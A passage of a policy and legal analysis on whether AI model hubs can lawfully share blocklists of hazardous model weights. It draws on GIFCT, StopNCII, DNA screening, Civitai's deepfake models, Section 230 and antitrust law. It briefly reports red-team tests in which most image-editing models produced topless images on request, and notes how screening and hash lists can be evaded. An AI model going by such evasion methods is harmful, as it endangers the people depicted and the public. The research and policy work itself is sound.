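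The version of the ban that the European Parliament backed in spring 2026 exempted systems with effective measures to stop users making these images, which suggests that the ban might cover general image models without such measures. Open-weight models would be hard to judge by that standard, since their users can remove the safeguards. Regulators have barely begun to apply the ban, so hubs can't yet know how they will treat weights.

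No American federal statute specifically makes it a crime to possess a model because it can produce abuse images. Prosecutors might try to use the law on the images themselves, which covers stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". If a model had memorised an abuse photograph well enough to reproduce it, they could argue that the weights contained the photograph. No court appears to have accepted this argument, and it would not cover a model that produces only new images.

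Tennessee has come closest to the British offence. A 2025 law there makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-made abuse material. Defendants might challenge the law using *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, at least where a model produces only images of children who don't exist. Texas passed a narrower law the same year. It prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing such material, so it doesn't cover a developer with any other genuine aim. The Texas attorney general enforces it through civil penalties.

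### Laws on tools and instructions for crime

For models that help with hacking, the closest British law is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It covers "articles", which include programs and electronic data, so it could cover weights. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending someone to use it for a computer crime, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. Simply having an article is not an offence under this section. The maximum sentence is two years.

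Adam Mudd pleaded guilty to an offence of this kind after creating Titanium Stresser, a paid service that customers used in more than 1.7 million attacks to knock websites offline. A company that releases a capable coding model is in a very different position. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors should consider whether an article was developed solely for computer crime and whether it is widely used for lawful work. Both factors would favour the developers of most general coding models.

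Hubs might worry more about the rule on belief. If a hub's moderators learn that criminals are downloading a model and leave it up, a prosecutor could argue that the hub believes further misuse is likely. That would give the hub a strong reason to remove the file, but it would not make the file illegal on another hub whose moderators had not heard about the downloads. If the first hub shared its evidence, the other hubs might have to reconsider hosting the model too.

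Section 3A helped Britain meet its obligations under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. The article covers devices, including programs, "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, and requires intent that they be used for such a crime. It expressly excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would find this too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal could use. They expected the compromise to exclude most tools with both lawful and criminal uses, and most coding models would be among the tools excluded. Countries can opt out of much of the article, and the United States did so for tools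 designed mainly to damage data or disrupt computers.

For biological and chemical hazards, the closest American law is section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, which Congress passed in 1999. It covers teaching people to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. These weapons include toxic chemicals, biological agents and toxins. The maximum sentence is 20 years. To convict, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the information to further a federal crime of violence, or knew that the recipient intended to use it that way. In 1997, the Justice Department advised Congress that a ban would need a requirement like this to satisfy the First Amendment.

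Sherman Austin, a young Californian activist, received a one-year prison sentence under this law in 2003 because his website carried someone else's guide to making explosives. Austin pleaded guilty to distributing the guide intending that readers use it for violence, so his case gives little support for prosecuting a hub that hosts a model but doesn't share the uploader's aims.

One British offence comes closer to a test of capability. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers collecting or possessing information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors need not prove a terrorist purpose, but a reasonable excuse is a defence. The maximum sentence is 15 years. In 2009, the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes everyday material such as a train timetable.

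A prosecutor might argue that a model able to explain how to make a weapon is a record of that information. This would extend the law considerably, because a model generates its answers and the same weights can also be used to plan a train journey. If courts accepted the argument, section 58 could cover many ordinary models, and their users would have to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse.

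### Three files on one hub

Suppose a user uploads a LoRA to a hub, and its maker trained it on abuse images of a known victim. Once section 72 is in force, anyone in England who knowingly keeps this file will commit an offence, unless a narrow defence applies. A listing body could confirm how the maker trained it, add its hash to the blocklist and cite the statute. Every exact copy would meet the same legal definition, so British hubs could refuse copies without investigating each uploader. A hub in an American state with no similar law would need another basis for refusing them, such as its own terms.

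Another user uploads a general image model that can produce abuse images if prompted in the right way. Nobody made it for that purpose, so section 46A probably doesn't cover it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight image model, is a less comfortable case. It was trained on pictures selected from a public index called LAION-5B, and David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2023 that the index contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. Even if some of these were in the training data, the developers had not set out to make a generator of abuse images. A blocklist based on what a model can do might have to include Stable Diffusion 1.5, along with many other image models that have lawful uses.

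The third file is a text model without safeguards that gives accurate help with producing a dangerous pathogen. Neither section 46A nor the Computer Misuse Act covers it. If the uploader urges readers to use the model in an attack, American prosecutors could consider section 842(p), though they would have to persuade a court that weights count as information about a weapon. Section 842(p) doesn't apply to a researcher who uploads the same file, with the same hash, to show other scientists that its safeguards are gone, because she doesn't intend it to be used in an attack.

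A list of hazardous models would treat both uploads alike, because the file can help an attacker no matter who posted it. This is a reasonable way to judge the danger, but the main criminal laws on tools and instructions don't use it. Borrowing the "made or adapted" test from section 46A wouldn't solve the problem either. Companies build the strongest open-weight models for general use, so under that test a listing body could block a weak model tuned for hackers but would have to leave up a general model that was much better at hacking.

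## Have shared lists worked for material that is not illegal everywhere?

Three existing schemes check for material that many people can legally possess. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that began as an alliance of technology companies, keeps hashes of terrorist images and videos. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, keeps hashes of intimate pictures that the people in them don't want shared. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous genetic sequences. Possessing this material is not a crime everywhere, so each scheme needs another reason for listing it.

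### Terrorist images and the UN sanctions list

An American can lawfully keep an Islamic State recruitment video, and a journalist may have a good reason to show part of one. According to the legal scholar Evelyn Douek in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), this made technology companies wary of a shared database of terrorist content in 2016. Executives pointed out that people disagree far more about what counts as terrorist speech than about what counts as a child abuse image. One technology officer predicted that when governments heard about a central database, "they would all come knocking". But after attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators were threatening to pass laws if companies did not act voluntarily, and the companies announced the database by the end of the year. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) followed in 2017 with four founding members.

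At first, the companies listed only images and videos made by groups on a UN Security Council sanctions list, which covers al-Qaida, Islamic State and their associates. This meant they did not have to decide which organisations were terrorist. They still had to judge whether a listed group had made an image or video and whether the content was serious enough to include.

The UN list soon proved too narrow. In March 2019, a white supremacist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the companies created a separate label so that they could share hashes of his footage. They later allowed hashes of footage that other attackers film of their own violence. GIFCT (2021) argued that the database "can and must evolve" to cover material such as attackers' manifestos, and GIFCT has since added manifestos and some branded propaganda. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021),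 which GIFCT commissioned from the nonprofit consultancy, found that relying on the UN list could discriminate against Muslims while missing many of the ideologies behind terrorism.

Members can now label a hash by the content's link to the UN list, the behaviour it shows, or the attack it comes from. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) explains that members can add footage from a new attack only after GIFCT's board formally activates an incident procedure. Companies still define terrorism slightly differently, so GIFCT tries to include only severe material that most of them agree on. The shared definition can therefore be narrower than a member's own rules.

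### What happens after a match

When an upload matches a hash that another member added, the platform can send the upload to a human reviewer, and the platform then decides what to do under its own terms of service. GIFCT stresses that adding a hash doesn't automatically remove anything from another member's site.

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for roughly 408,000 distinct items (about 329,000 images and 79,000 videos), because many hashes belong to slightly different copies of the same picture or video. GIFCT's *Annual & Transparency Report 2024* (2025) also gave about 408,000 distinct items, but the database has since gained some 123,500 hashes. Most of the growth therefore probably came from new versions of items already listed, although removals may have offset some new items. A blocklist of model weights could also grow this way if people altered listed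 files.

About 92% of the hashes have a behavioural label, and roughly three quarters of those concern content that glorifies terrorist acts. Recruitment and instruction, the category closest to models that help people do harm, accounts for about 6%.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. GitHub, which hosts software code, and Anthropic joined that year. X, a founding member as Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work. Members don't have to use the database. GIFCT lists 23 services as connected to the database or in the process of connecting, and neither GitHub nor Anthropic is among them.

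These figures cover only the database's contents. They don't show how many uploads it caught, how many of those the platforms removed, or how many removals they later reversed. GIFCT's scheme has clearly worked as a way for competitors to share a list, but the public can't tell how much terrorist material it has kept offline.

### How members correct mistakes

Members who disagree with an entry can leave feedback that the other members can see. In an example from GIFCT (2022), feedback on two hashes led the company that had added them to review the content again. It was a music video with nothing violent, graphic or explicit in it, and the company removed the hashes.

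By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2% of hashes, and most of it agreed with the listing. In 2022, they had given feedback on 1.63% of hashes and objected to about 6% of those. That 6% can't be used as an error rate for the whole database, because members don't choose hashes for feedback at random.

In 2022, GIFCT also asked several members to check random samples of the hashes they had added. They reported no significant quality errors, though they corrected a few labels and removed a few entries. They couldn't check some hashes because they had deleted the original picture or video under their privacy rules. GIFCT couldn't check those either, since it never receives the originals.

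An organisation that listed model weights should therefore keep a copy of each file, or make sure that someone else does. Otherwise nobody could repeat the tests when a developer objected. The copies would need strong security, because a collection of the most hazardous models would attract thieves. BSR heard the same objection to a central archive of terrorist content, which some people called a "honeypot". Almost everyone it consulted still wanted outside reviewers to examine the database, but they disagreed about how.

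### Douek's "content cartels"

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for platforms that cooperate to remove content or people without adequate oversight. She accepts that cooperation can help. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with Islamic State supporters. The owner had trouble moderating posts in Arabic. He could have removed all Arabic text, but joining GIFCT gave him a more precise way to find propaganda.

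She mainly objects that sharing a list spreads mistakes and makes it harder to find out who made them. In early 2020, nobody outside the group knew what the database contained or which company had added a given entry, and no independent body could audit it. Small platforms didn't have time to check each match, so they tended to adopt large companies' decisions. After the Christchurch attack, members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes, but outsiders couldn't tell whether any of them blocked legitimate news reports. Counting hashes also rewards companies for adding entries, even inaccurate ones.

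BSR looked into the worry about small platforms, but people familiar with these companies said that many reviewed content by hand because they couldn't afford automated moderation. Small model hubs would find manual review much harder. Civitai lacked the hardware to test its models at full scale, and a hub with fewer resources would probably treat the list as final.

Government influence is another concern. In April 2019, a French police unit asked the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 web addresses, calling them terrorist propaganda. The addresses included Project Gutenberg's page of public-domain books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. In a letter published by the digital-rights organisation CDT (2020), civil-society groups warned that giving officials seats on GIFCT's advisory committee risked censorship outside the law.

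GIFCT has answered much of this criticism. It became an independent nonprofit, took over management of the database from Meta in 2022 and withdrew access from five companies that were not members. It publishes its criteria and more detailed figures, and governments can't see the database or add to it. Researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium, led a review of the database in 2024, and GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out their recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025.

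The reforms do less about appeals. Members must let users appeal to the platform that removed their content. Douek wanted a successful appeal on one platform to feed back into the database, so that the user would not have to repeat it everywhere else. BSR suggested automatically suspending any hash that enough members dispute, because only the company that added a hash could remove it. According to its 2025 description of the database, GIFCT still leaves removals to the members. The description mentions neither proposal, nor an outside audit of individual entries.

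At a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a human-rights body for technology companies, one participant argued that refusing to use shared lists probably carried greater risks to human rights than using them, especially for children and victims of violence. But the Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) also warns that entries made for one purpose can gradually be used for others, and that people whose content is removed may get no explanation.

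Douek's test for when platforms should cooperate is the part of her argument most useful for weights. She supports cooperation on material that is illegal and fairly easy to define, if small platforms can't build the detection tools themselves and someone oversees the work. When the material is legal and contested, and platforms have no technical tools to share, she thinks each should set its own rules and defend them openly. Hazardous weights fall between these cases, because they are lawful and people disagree about which are too dangerous, but small hubs need technical help to identify them. In such cases Douek would consider how common the material is, how accurate the technology is, how serious the harm could be and how much people dispute the definition. Those factors favour a short list of the most dangerous models over a long list of every model a hub might object to.

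### Intimate images and the consent of the person shown

NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images. A nude photograph of an adult is usually lawful to own, and the person in it may have sent it willingly. Publishing it without that person's consent is abuse. StopNCII therefore lets that person decide whether to add it to the shared list.

The British charity SWGfL launched StopNCII with Meta in December 2021. An adult who fears that someone will post an intimate picture of them selects it on their own phone or computer. Software on the device computes a hash of the picture, and only the hash leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which include Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and Pornhub. When a company finds a match, it checks the picture against its own rules on intimate images before removing it. The person can withdraw the case later.

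This protects privacy better than a scheme Facebook tried in 2017, which asked people to send the company their pictures for an employee to review. But nobody at StopNCII can confirm what the picture shows or that the person submitting it is the person in it. Someone could submit an embarrassing but innocent photograph of a politician, and StopNCII would depend on the platform's reviewer to notice. Unlike the Internet Watch Foundation, StopNCII therefore leaves verification until after a match.

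In one of the clearer results, Microsoft reported that a trial in its Bing search engine had led it to act on 268,899 images by the end of August 2024. This is considerable evidence that a list can be useful without a finding that each image is illegal. It helps that a reviewer can usually recognise an intimate image at a glance, and that few people would defend publishing one against its subject's wishes.

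The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The conditions differ for real and fake images, and the Act did not make possessing them a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, which gives them a reason to use hashes. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these removal duties.

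The Act doesn't require platforms to share hashes with each other, so a person who relies on it alone has to write to each site. It protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Removing an image therefore carries very little risk for a platform, while leaving it up can lead to a penalty. The Act has no procedure for the uploader to contest a removal, and before it passed, digital-rights groups warned that people would use false requests to suppress lawful speech.

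Congress thus required platforms to remove some material that remains lawful to possess, and gave them legal protection for doing so. A removal request must come from an identifiable person in the image or someone acting on their behalf. Model weights aren't an image, so the duty probably doesn't cover an add-on file that makes fake nudes of a particular woman, though it would cover sample pictures posted beside the file.

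### Dangerous DNA and checks on the customer

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA by sending the sequence they want to a company, which makes the molecules and posts them. This is useful for research, but it could also let someone obtain parts of a dangerous virus without access to a sample. American scientists showed in 2002 that they could build infectious poliovirus from pieces of DNA they had ordered.

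Several large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders and customers. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The companies look for sequences of concern, which experts define in two steps.

First, officials and scientists decide which organisms and toxins are dangerous. The main American list covers "select agents" such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Congress told the health department to consider how a pathogen affects people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. It also required the department to review the list at least every two years.

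Then someone has to decide which parts of a listed organism's DNA to flag. The anthrax bacterium shares many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so flagging all of its DNA would stop a lot of innocent work. Usually, software searches a large public database for the closest known match to the customer's sequence. It flags the order if that match belongs to a listed organism, unless the same sequence also appears in an unlisted one.

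This method can miss a dangerous gene from an organism that isn't on any list. A 2024 White House framework would therefore have extended the definition in October 2026 to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. It would also have reduced the shortest stretch that companies should check from 200 letters to 50. Like GIFCT, the DNA industry started with an official list and found that it also needed to judge the material itself.

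A flagged order goes to a trained reviewer. If the concern remains, the company checks the customer's identity and institution and asks what the DNA is for. It may contact the institution's biosafety officer. If the answers don't satisfy the company, it can refuse the order and report it to the FBI.

Companies don't reject every match, because developers of vaccines and diagnostic tests need these sequences. Deleting the information would achieve little, because the genomes of many dangerous pathogens are in public databases. The manufacturer controls a physical product and sends it to a known address, so it can supply one customer and refuse another. A mistaken match usually only delays a legitimate customer, who can explain before the company decides.

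However, tests have found serious gaps in screening. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025, Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. They did not make the proteins, so they couldn't say how many would work. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Screening can therefore catch altered material, but only if someone keeps testing and updating it.

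American policy has been unsettled since 2025. Under the 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that said they screened their orders. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. No new version had appeared by the start of 2026, which left the October 2026 expansion in doubt. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a screening requirement on federally funded institutions, with real enforcement, and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Early in 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen orders.

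### Which of these would work for weights?

An official list of actors would be the easiest to apply, but it would be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. If hubs blocked everything from a listed organisation, they would remove its harmless translation model and leave up a cyberattack model from an unknown user. People can also alter a listed organisation's model and upload it under a new name. The approach might suit a few models that a UN-listed terrorist group had made for its own supporters, but GIFCT's experience suggests that hubs would soon want to add other models.

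A lack of consent could justify listing a model that imitates a real person, because that person can object. Consent can't settle whether to list a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because its possible victims don't yet know they are at risk, and none of them has a special right to decide for the rest. A developer could ask hubs to block a stolen copy of its model, but this would protect the developer's property, whether or not the model was dangerous.

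Expert classification fits hazardous weights best, because it sorts material by what it can do. Experts would need to agree on criteria for models as specific as those for pathogens, and reconsider them more often than every two years. They would also start with less evidence than scientists have gathered in well over a century of studying anthrax, and a model's abilities may change when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools.

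The DNA industry's check on customers would be harder to copy. Hubs let people download most models without asking who they are or why they want them. Hugging Face lets publishers restrict a model to users whose requests they approve, so hubs could respond to a match by requiring approval instead of deleting the file. A security company could then obtain a model that the hub withheld from anonymous users. But someone other than the publisher would have to approve requests if the publisher had built the model for criminals.

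Approval also protects a model file less well than it protects a DNA sample. Someone who receives DNA has to do laboratory work to copy it and must post it to pass it on, but an approved user can upload a model to another hub in an afternoon. Other hubs would then have to recognise the file and apply similar checks. Even then, the checks would help most with a new model that few people had downloaded. If thousands of people already had the model, the checks would mainly inconvenience honest users who applied for approval.

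## Can hubs block lawful weights under their own terms, and share the list?

A hub acting alone can almost certainly refuse a lawful model. American hubs are private companies, so the First Amendment doesn't oblige them to host anything, and their terms usually let them remove whatever they like. Sharing a blocklist is riskier, because competition law treats an agreement among companies more strictly than a decision by one of them, and because whoever runs the list may have no contract with the developers whose models are on it.

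### What Hugging Face's rules allow

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content it has a concern about "at any time, at our sole discretion", and to close an account without a reason or notice. The terms cap an uploader's claim for money lost through a removal at what the uploader paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service, except in cases of fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct. Users accept new terms by continuing to use the site ten days after Hugging Face posts them, so the company could quickly add a clause about a shared list.

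A separate content policy describes what the company expects to remove. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reprints the version in force in August 2023. That version prohibited malicious code and content that "promotes high-risk activities", listing weapons development as an example alongside gambling and plagiarism. Under the version dated April 2025, clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to an excerpt on ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms.

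Many of these rules depend on what a model is "designed" for or what it "promotes", so they are a poor fit for a general coding model that happens to be good at hacking, as is Britain's "made or adapted" test. To remove such a model, Hugging Face would probably have to rely on its right to remove anything it finds concerning. That right is legally sufficient, but it would give other hubs no standard to apply.

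One clause comes closer to a test of what a model can do. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas says this duty applies to Australian users. A similar clause about cyberattacks or biological weapons would give hubs a clearer basis for removing a general-purpose model whose developer had taken no precautions.

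An uploader who disagrees with a removal can email Hugging Face's legal department. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the policy also mentions independent dispute bodies, which European Union law provides for. An uploader accused of copyright infringement has a clearer way to respond than one accused of publishing a dangerous model. They can send a counter-notice, and the claimant then has 14 business days to take legal action.

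### Models as content and as tools

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are unusually hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. A model can contain content because it memorises some of its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open-weight language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. If anyone can easily extract an illegal document from a model, hosting the model is much like hosting the document.

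A hub that treats the model as a tool must decide whether to judge it by what the developer intended, what people have already done with it, or what they could do with it. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches with legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to assess, because a moderator can often read it in the model's title and description. The other approaches require the hub to monitor what happens outside the hub or run tests.

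Hugging Face faced this choice in 2022, before it had a content policy that covered models. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, further trained GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" forum, which is notorious for racism. He let the bot post on the forum more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model up with more warnings but removing its demonstration page. Staff later blocked it completely because they couldn't find a way to restrict it to researchers.

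GitHub, which also hosts some models, has dealt with hacking tools for much longer. It hosts Metasploit, a collection of working attacks that security testers use to check their clients' systems. In 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration code for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, which hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers were angry, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then drafted a rule against tools that support ongoing attacks, but after consulting its users it adopted a narrower rule against delivering malware from GitHub's own servers. If GitHub joined a blocklist of cyber models, it might have to refuse a model that writes attack code while still hosting attack code such as Metasploit.

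Hubs can also use their rules to remove material that has nothing to do with safety. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that appeared to imitate the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader, relying on a ban on political activities in the licence of the software behind the model. The company later indicated that the rightsholder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials were behind the request. When Chinese authorities asked GitHub to remove similar voice models in 2021, many stayed accessible in Europe. If Hugging Face had added its model to a shared list that gave no reasons, other hubs could have blocked political satire without knowing it.

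### How banned Civitai models reached Hugging Face

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation, and its staff told users that they had copied their terms from standard hosting agreements. In 2023, it banned sexual images of real people but continued to host models that imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Civitai's rules focused on the pictures displayed on the site and did not explicitly prohibit models of identifiable people who had not consented. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai and found that users had tailored 33,804 of them, about 15%, to represent real people or marked them as doing so.

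Civitai went further under pressure from payment companies. In spring 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped models of real people from earning money, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It lost its card processor anyway and planned to stop taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That week it banned models of real people altogether, citing new American and European laws as well, as Maiberg reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025). Tensor.Art, a similar site, also blamed payment processors when it announced what it called a temporary restriction on pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

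The payment companies relied on contracts, as a hub does when it enforces its terms. They had more power over Civitai than Civitai had over its users, because a hub can't easily replace its card processor, while a user can take a file to another hub.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users had already started organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they had software for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had found more than 5,000 of the banned models there. The models' new pages had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them.

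The archivists had built a separate website where anyone could enter a model's old name, old address or hash and get a link to the copy on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their hashes, and its reporter used the spreadsheet to find the copies. In effect, the archivists were running a shared hash list to keep the models available.

Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to recognise and block exact copies as they arrived, if Civitai had sent it the hashes of the models it was removing. 404 Media says Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies that were found may have been a tenth of the total or less. The hashes could also have helped Hugging Face look for the rest.

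A hash match alone would not have settled whether Hugging Face should remove the model, however. Civitai had banned every model of a real person, whereas Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* treats Hugging Face's policy as explicitly covering models of identifiable people who have not consented, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly prohibits models of real people. Two of the models imitated Vladimir Putin, and someone might want those for satire. If an entry had recorded only Civitai's removal, Hugging Face would have had to investigate again or adopt Civitai's rule without having agreed to it.

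Some cases were easy to judge under the policy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes models with explicit filenames, mostly uploaded by a few accounts. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent it their URLs. A shared list can help hubs find such models faster, but each hub still has to act on what it finds.

Other hubs may not want to join, because a hub can attract users by hosting what its competitors refuse. SeaArt, another image-model site, has published a guide called "Where and how to find deleted Civitai models", which Wang and colleagues cite. If Hugging Face had started checking hashes, archivists could also have altered each file slightly and put the new hash on their website.

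### Popular image tools and the limits of a file list

In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, tested a different part of Hugging Face, the demonstration pages called Spaces. AI Forensics identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. It gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version in plain language, without trick prompts. Seven of the nine models complied.

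It also studied what people asked such tools to do, partly by creating Spaces of its own. It classified 73% of the requests it monitored as sexual, and 83% of those were for undressing or otherwise sexualising someone. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced. It tested only a few of the most prominent models, so the results don't give a rate for all image models on the site.

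A blocklist would be a clumsy way to deal with this, because blocking all seven models would also remove them for people who want to change a background or repair an old photograph. For a model that runs in a Space, Hugging Face could instead check requests and outputs before showing visitors the result. People could still avoid the check by downloading the weights, but casual visitors would lose the easiest way to misuse the model.

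In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images. This suggests hubs could test for at least some capabilities without waiting for user reports. A program can recognise a nude picture fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether instructions for making a pathogen were correct. Hubs also may not want to collect correct instructions.

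### Section 230 and lawsuits over blocking

A developer who loses access to a hub might sue for breach of contract, damage to its business or defamation. In the United States, the hub has a defence besides its terms: Section 230 of the Communications Act. Subsection (c)(1) is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but courts have also used it to dismiss many claims over posts that a website removed.

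Subsection (c)(2)(A) protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Paragraph (B), which doesn't mention good faith, protects a service that gives others the technical means to restrict such material. A hub that refused a listed model could rely on (A), while the organisation that supplied the hashes would seek protection under (B).

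The main case on paragraph (B) is *Zango v. Kaspersky*. Zango distributed software that showed people ads as they browsed the web. Kaspersky's security program blocked it, and Zango sued for claims including trade libel and interference with its business. In 2009, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Kaspersky was immune because it gave customers a way to filter material that Kaspersky considered objectionable. The company counted as an online service because its program regularly fetched updates from its servers.

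A listing body that supplied matching software and updated it from a central server would look quite similar to Kaspersky. One that emailed hubs a spreadsheet of hashes might find it harder to show that it was the kind of service the statute protects. In both cases, hub users would not have chosen the blocklist, whereas Kaspersky's customers had installed the filter on their own computers.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result in *Zango* but worried that a security company could use the immunity to block a competitor. That was the allegation in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*. Both companies sold programs for removing unwanted software. In 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began to flag Enigma's products as "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma claimed that Malwarebytes did this to take customers, while Malwarebytes said it was applying its criteria to programs its users disliked.

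In 2019, the same appeals court ruled by two votes to one that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. The court held that Enigma's allegations against Malwarebytes were enough for the case to continue, but did not find that Malwarebytes had such a motive. A developer who competes with a hub could make a similar allegation, and the hub might face years of litigation before it could show that it blocked the weights for safety reasons.

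The ruling is more helpful on what counts as "objectionable", because the court rejected the argument that the word covers only material like the sexual and violent content named before it. Models that help people attack computers could therefore qualify. Some lower courts elsewhere have read the word more narrowly, so a listing body couldn't count on the same answer nationwide.

Enigma's case returned to the appeals court in 2023 over the words Malwarebytes had used. The court held that calling a program "potentially unwanted" was an opinion, which false-advertising law doesn't cover. But "malicious" and "threat" could be factual claims when one security company applied them to another's product, so Enigma could try to prove them false. A nonprofit listing body doesn't compete with developers, so false-advertising law would probably not apply to it, but defamation or trade libel law might.

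The safest entry would report a test and its result, for example that a named version of a model completed 12 of 20 specified attacks. Anyone could check the claim, and truth would be a defence. A label such as "cyberweapon" would invite argument about what the word means and whether the developer intended the model to be one.

Organisations that maintain spam blocklists have already faced this kind of lawsuit. Spamhaus, then a British nonprofit, maintained a list that many email providers used to block spam. An American marketing company, e360 Insight, sued after Spamhaus listed it. Spamhaus stopped defending the case, and in 2006 a court ordered it to pay $11.7 million by default. After two appeals, e360 ended up with $3 because it couldn't prove its losses. The case took five years and ended without a ruling on how far Section 230 protects such a list.

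Section 230 also doesn't excuse a hub from keeping its own specific promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit appeals court allowed users to sue over an alleged promise in Facebook's terms to deal with fraudulent advertisers. A hub that promised every uploader an appeal against a listing, then ignored the appeals, could face a similar claim.

### When a joint refusal becomes an illegal boycott

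A company can usually choose whom it deals with, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If several hubs agree to refuse the same developer's model, the developer may sue them for a group boycott and, if it wins, recover three times its losses.

Courts automatically condemn some boycotts, especially when powerful competitors combine to cut a rival off from something it needs. They examine most others under the "rule of reason", asking how much power the companies have, how the agreement affects competition, and whether a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to automatically condemn a buying cooperative for expelling a member without a hearing, because the member had not shown that the cooperative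 controlled something the member needed to compete.

An older case is closer to a model blocklist. Radiant Burners made a gas heater and twice failed to get a seal of approval from the American Gas Association, which tested heaters for safety. Gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for use in the heater. Radiant claimed that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors influenced them. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that these allegations described an illegal boycott and let the case continue. A group that lists hazardous models could face the same complaint if its tests were unclear and its funders sold competing models.

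Hubs may not be able to defend the list under antitrust law just by arguing that it protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court said they had to justify the ban by its effect on competition, not by arguing that competition was dangerous. Hubs could argue that shared tests make their services more trustworthy and let small hubs screen files they couldn't afford to test. They would have a harder time explaining why they also had to promise one another not to host listed models.

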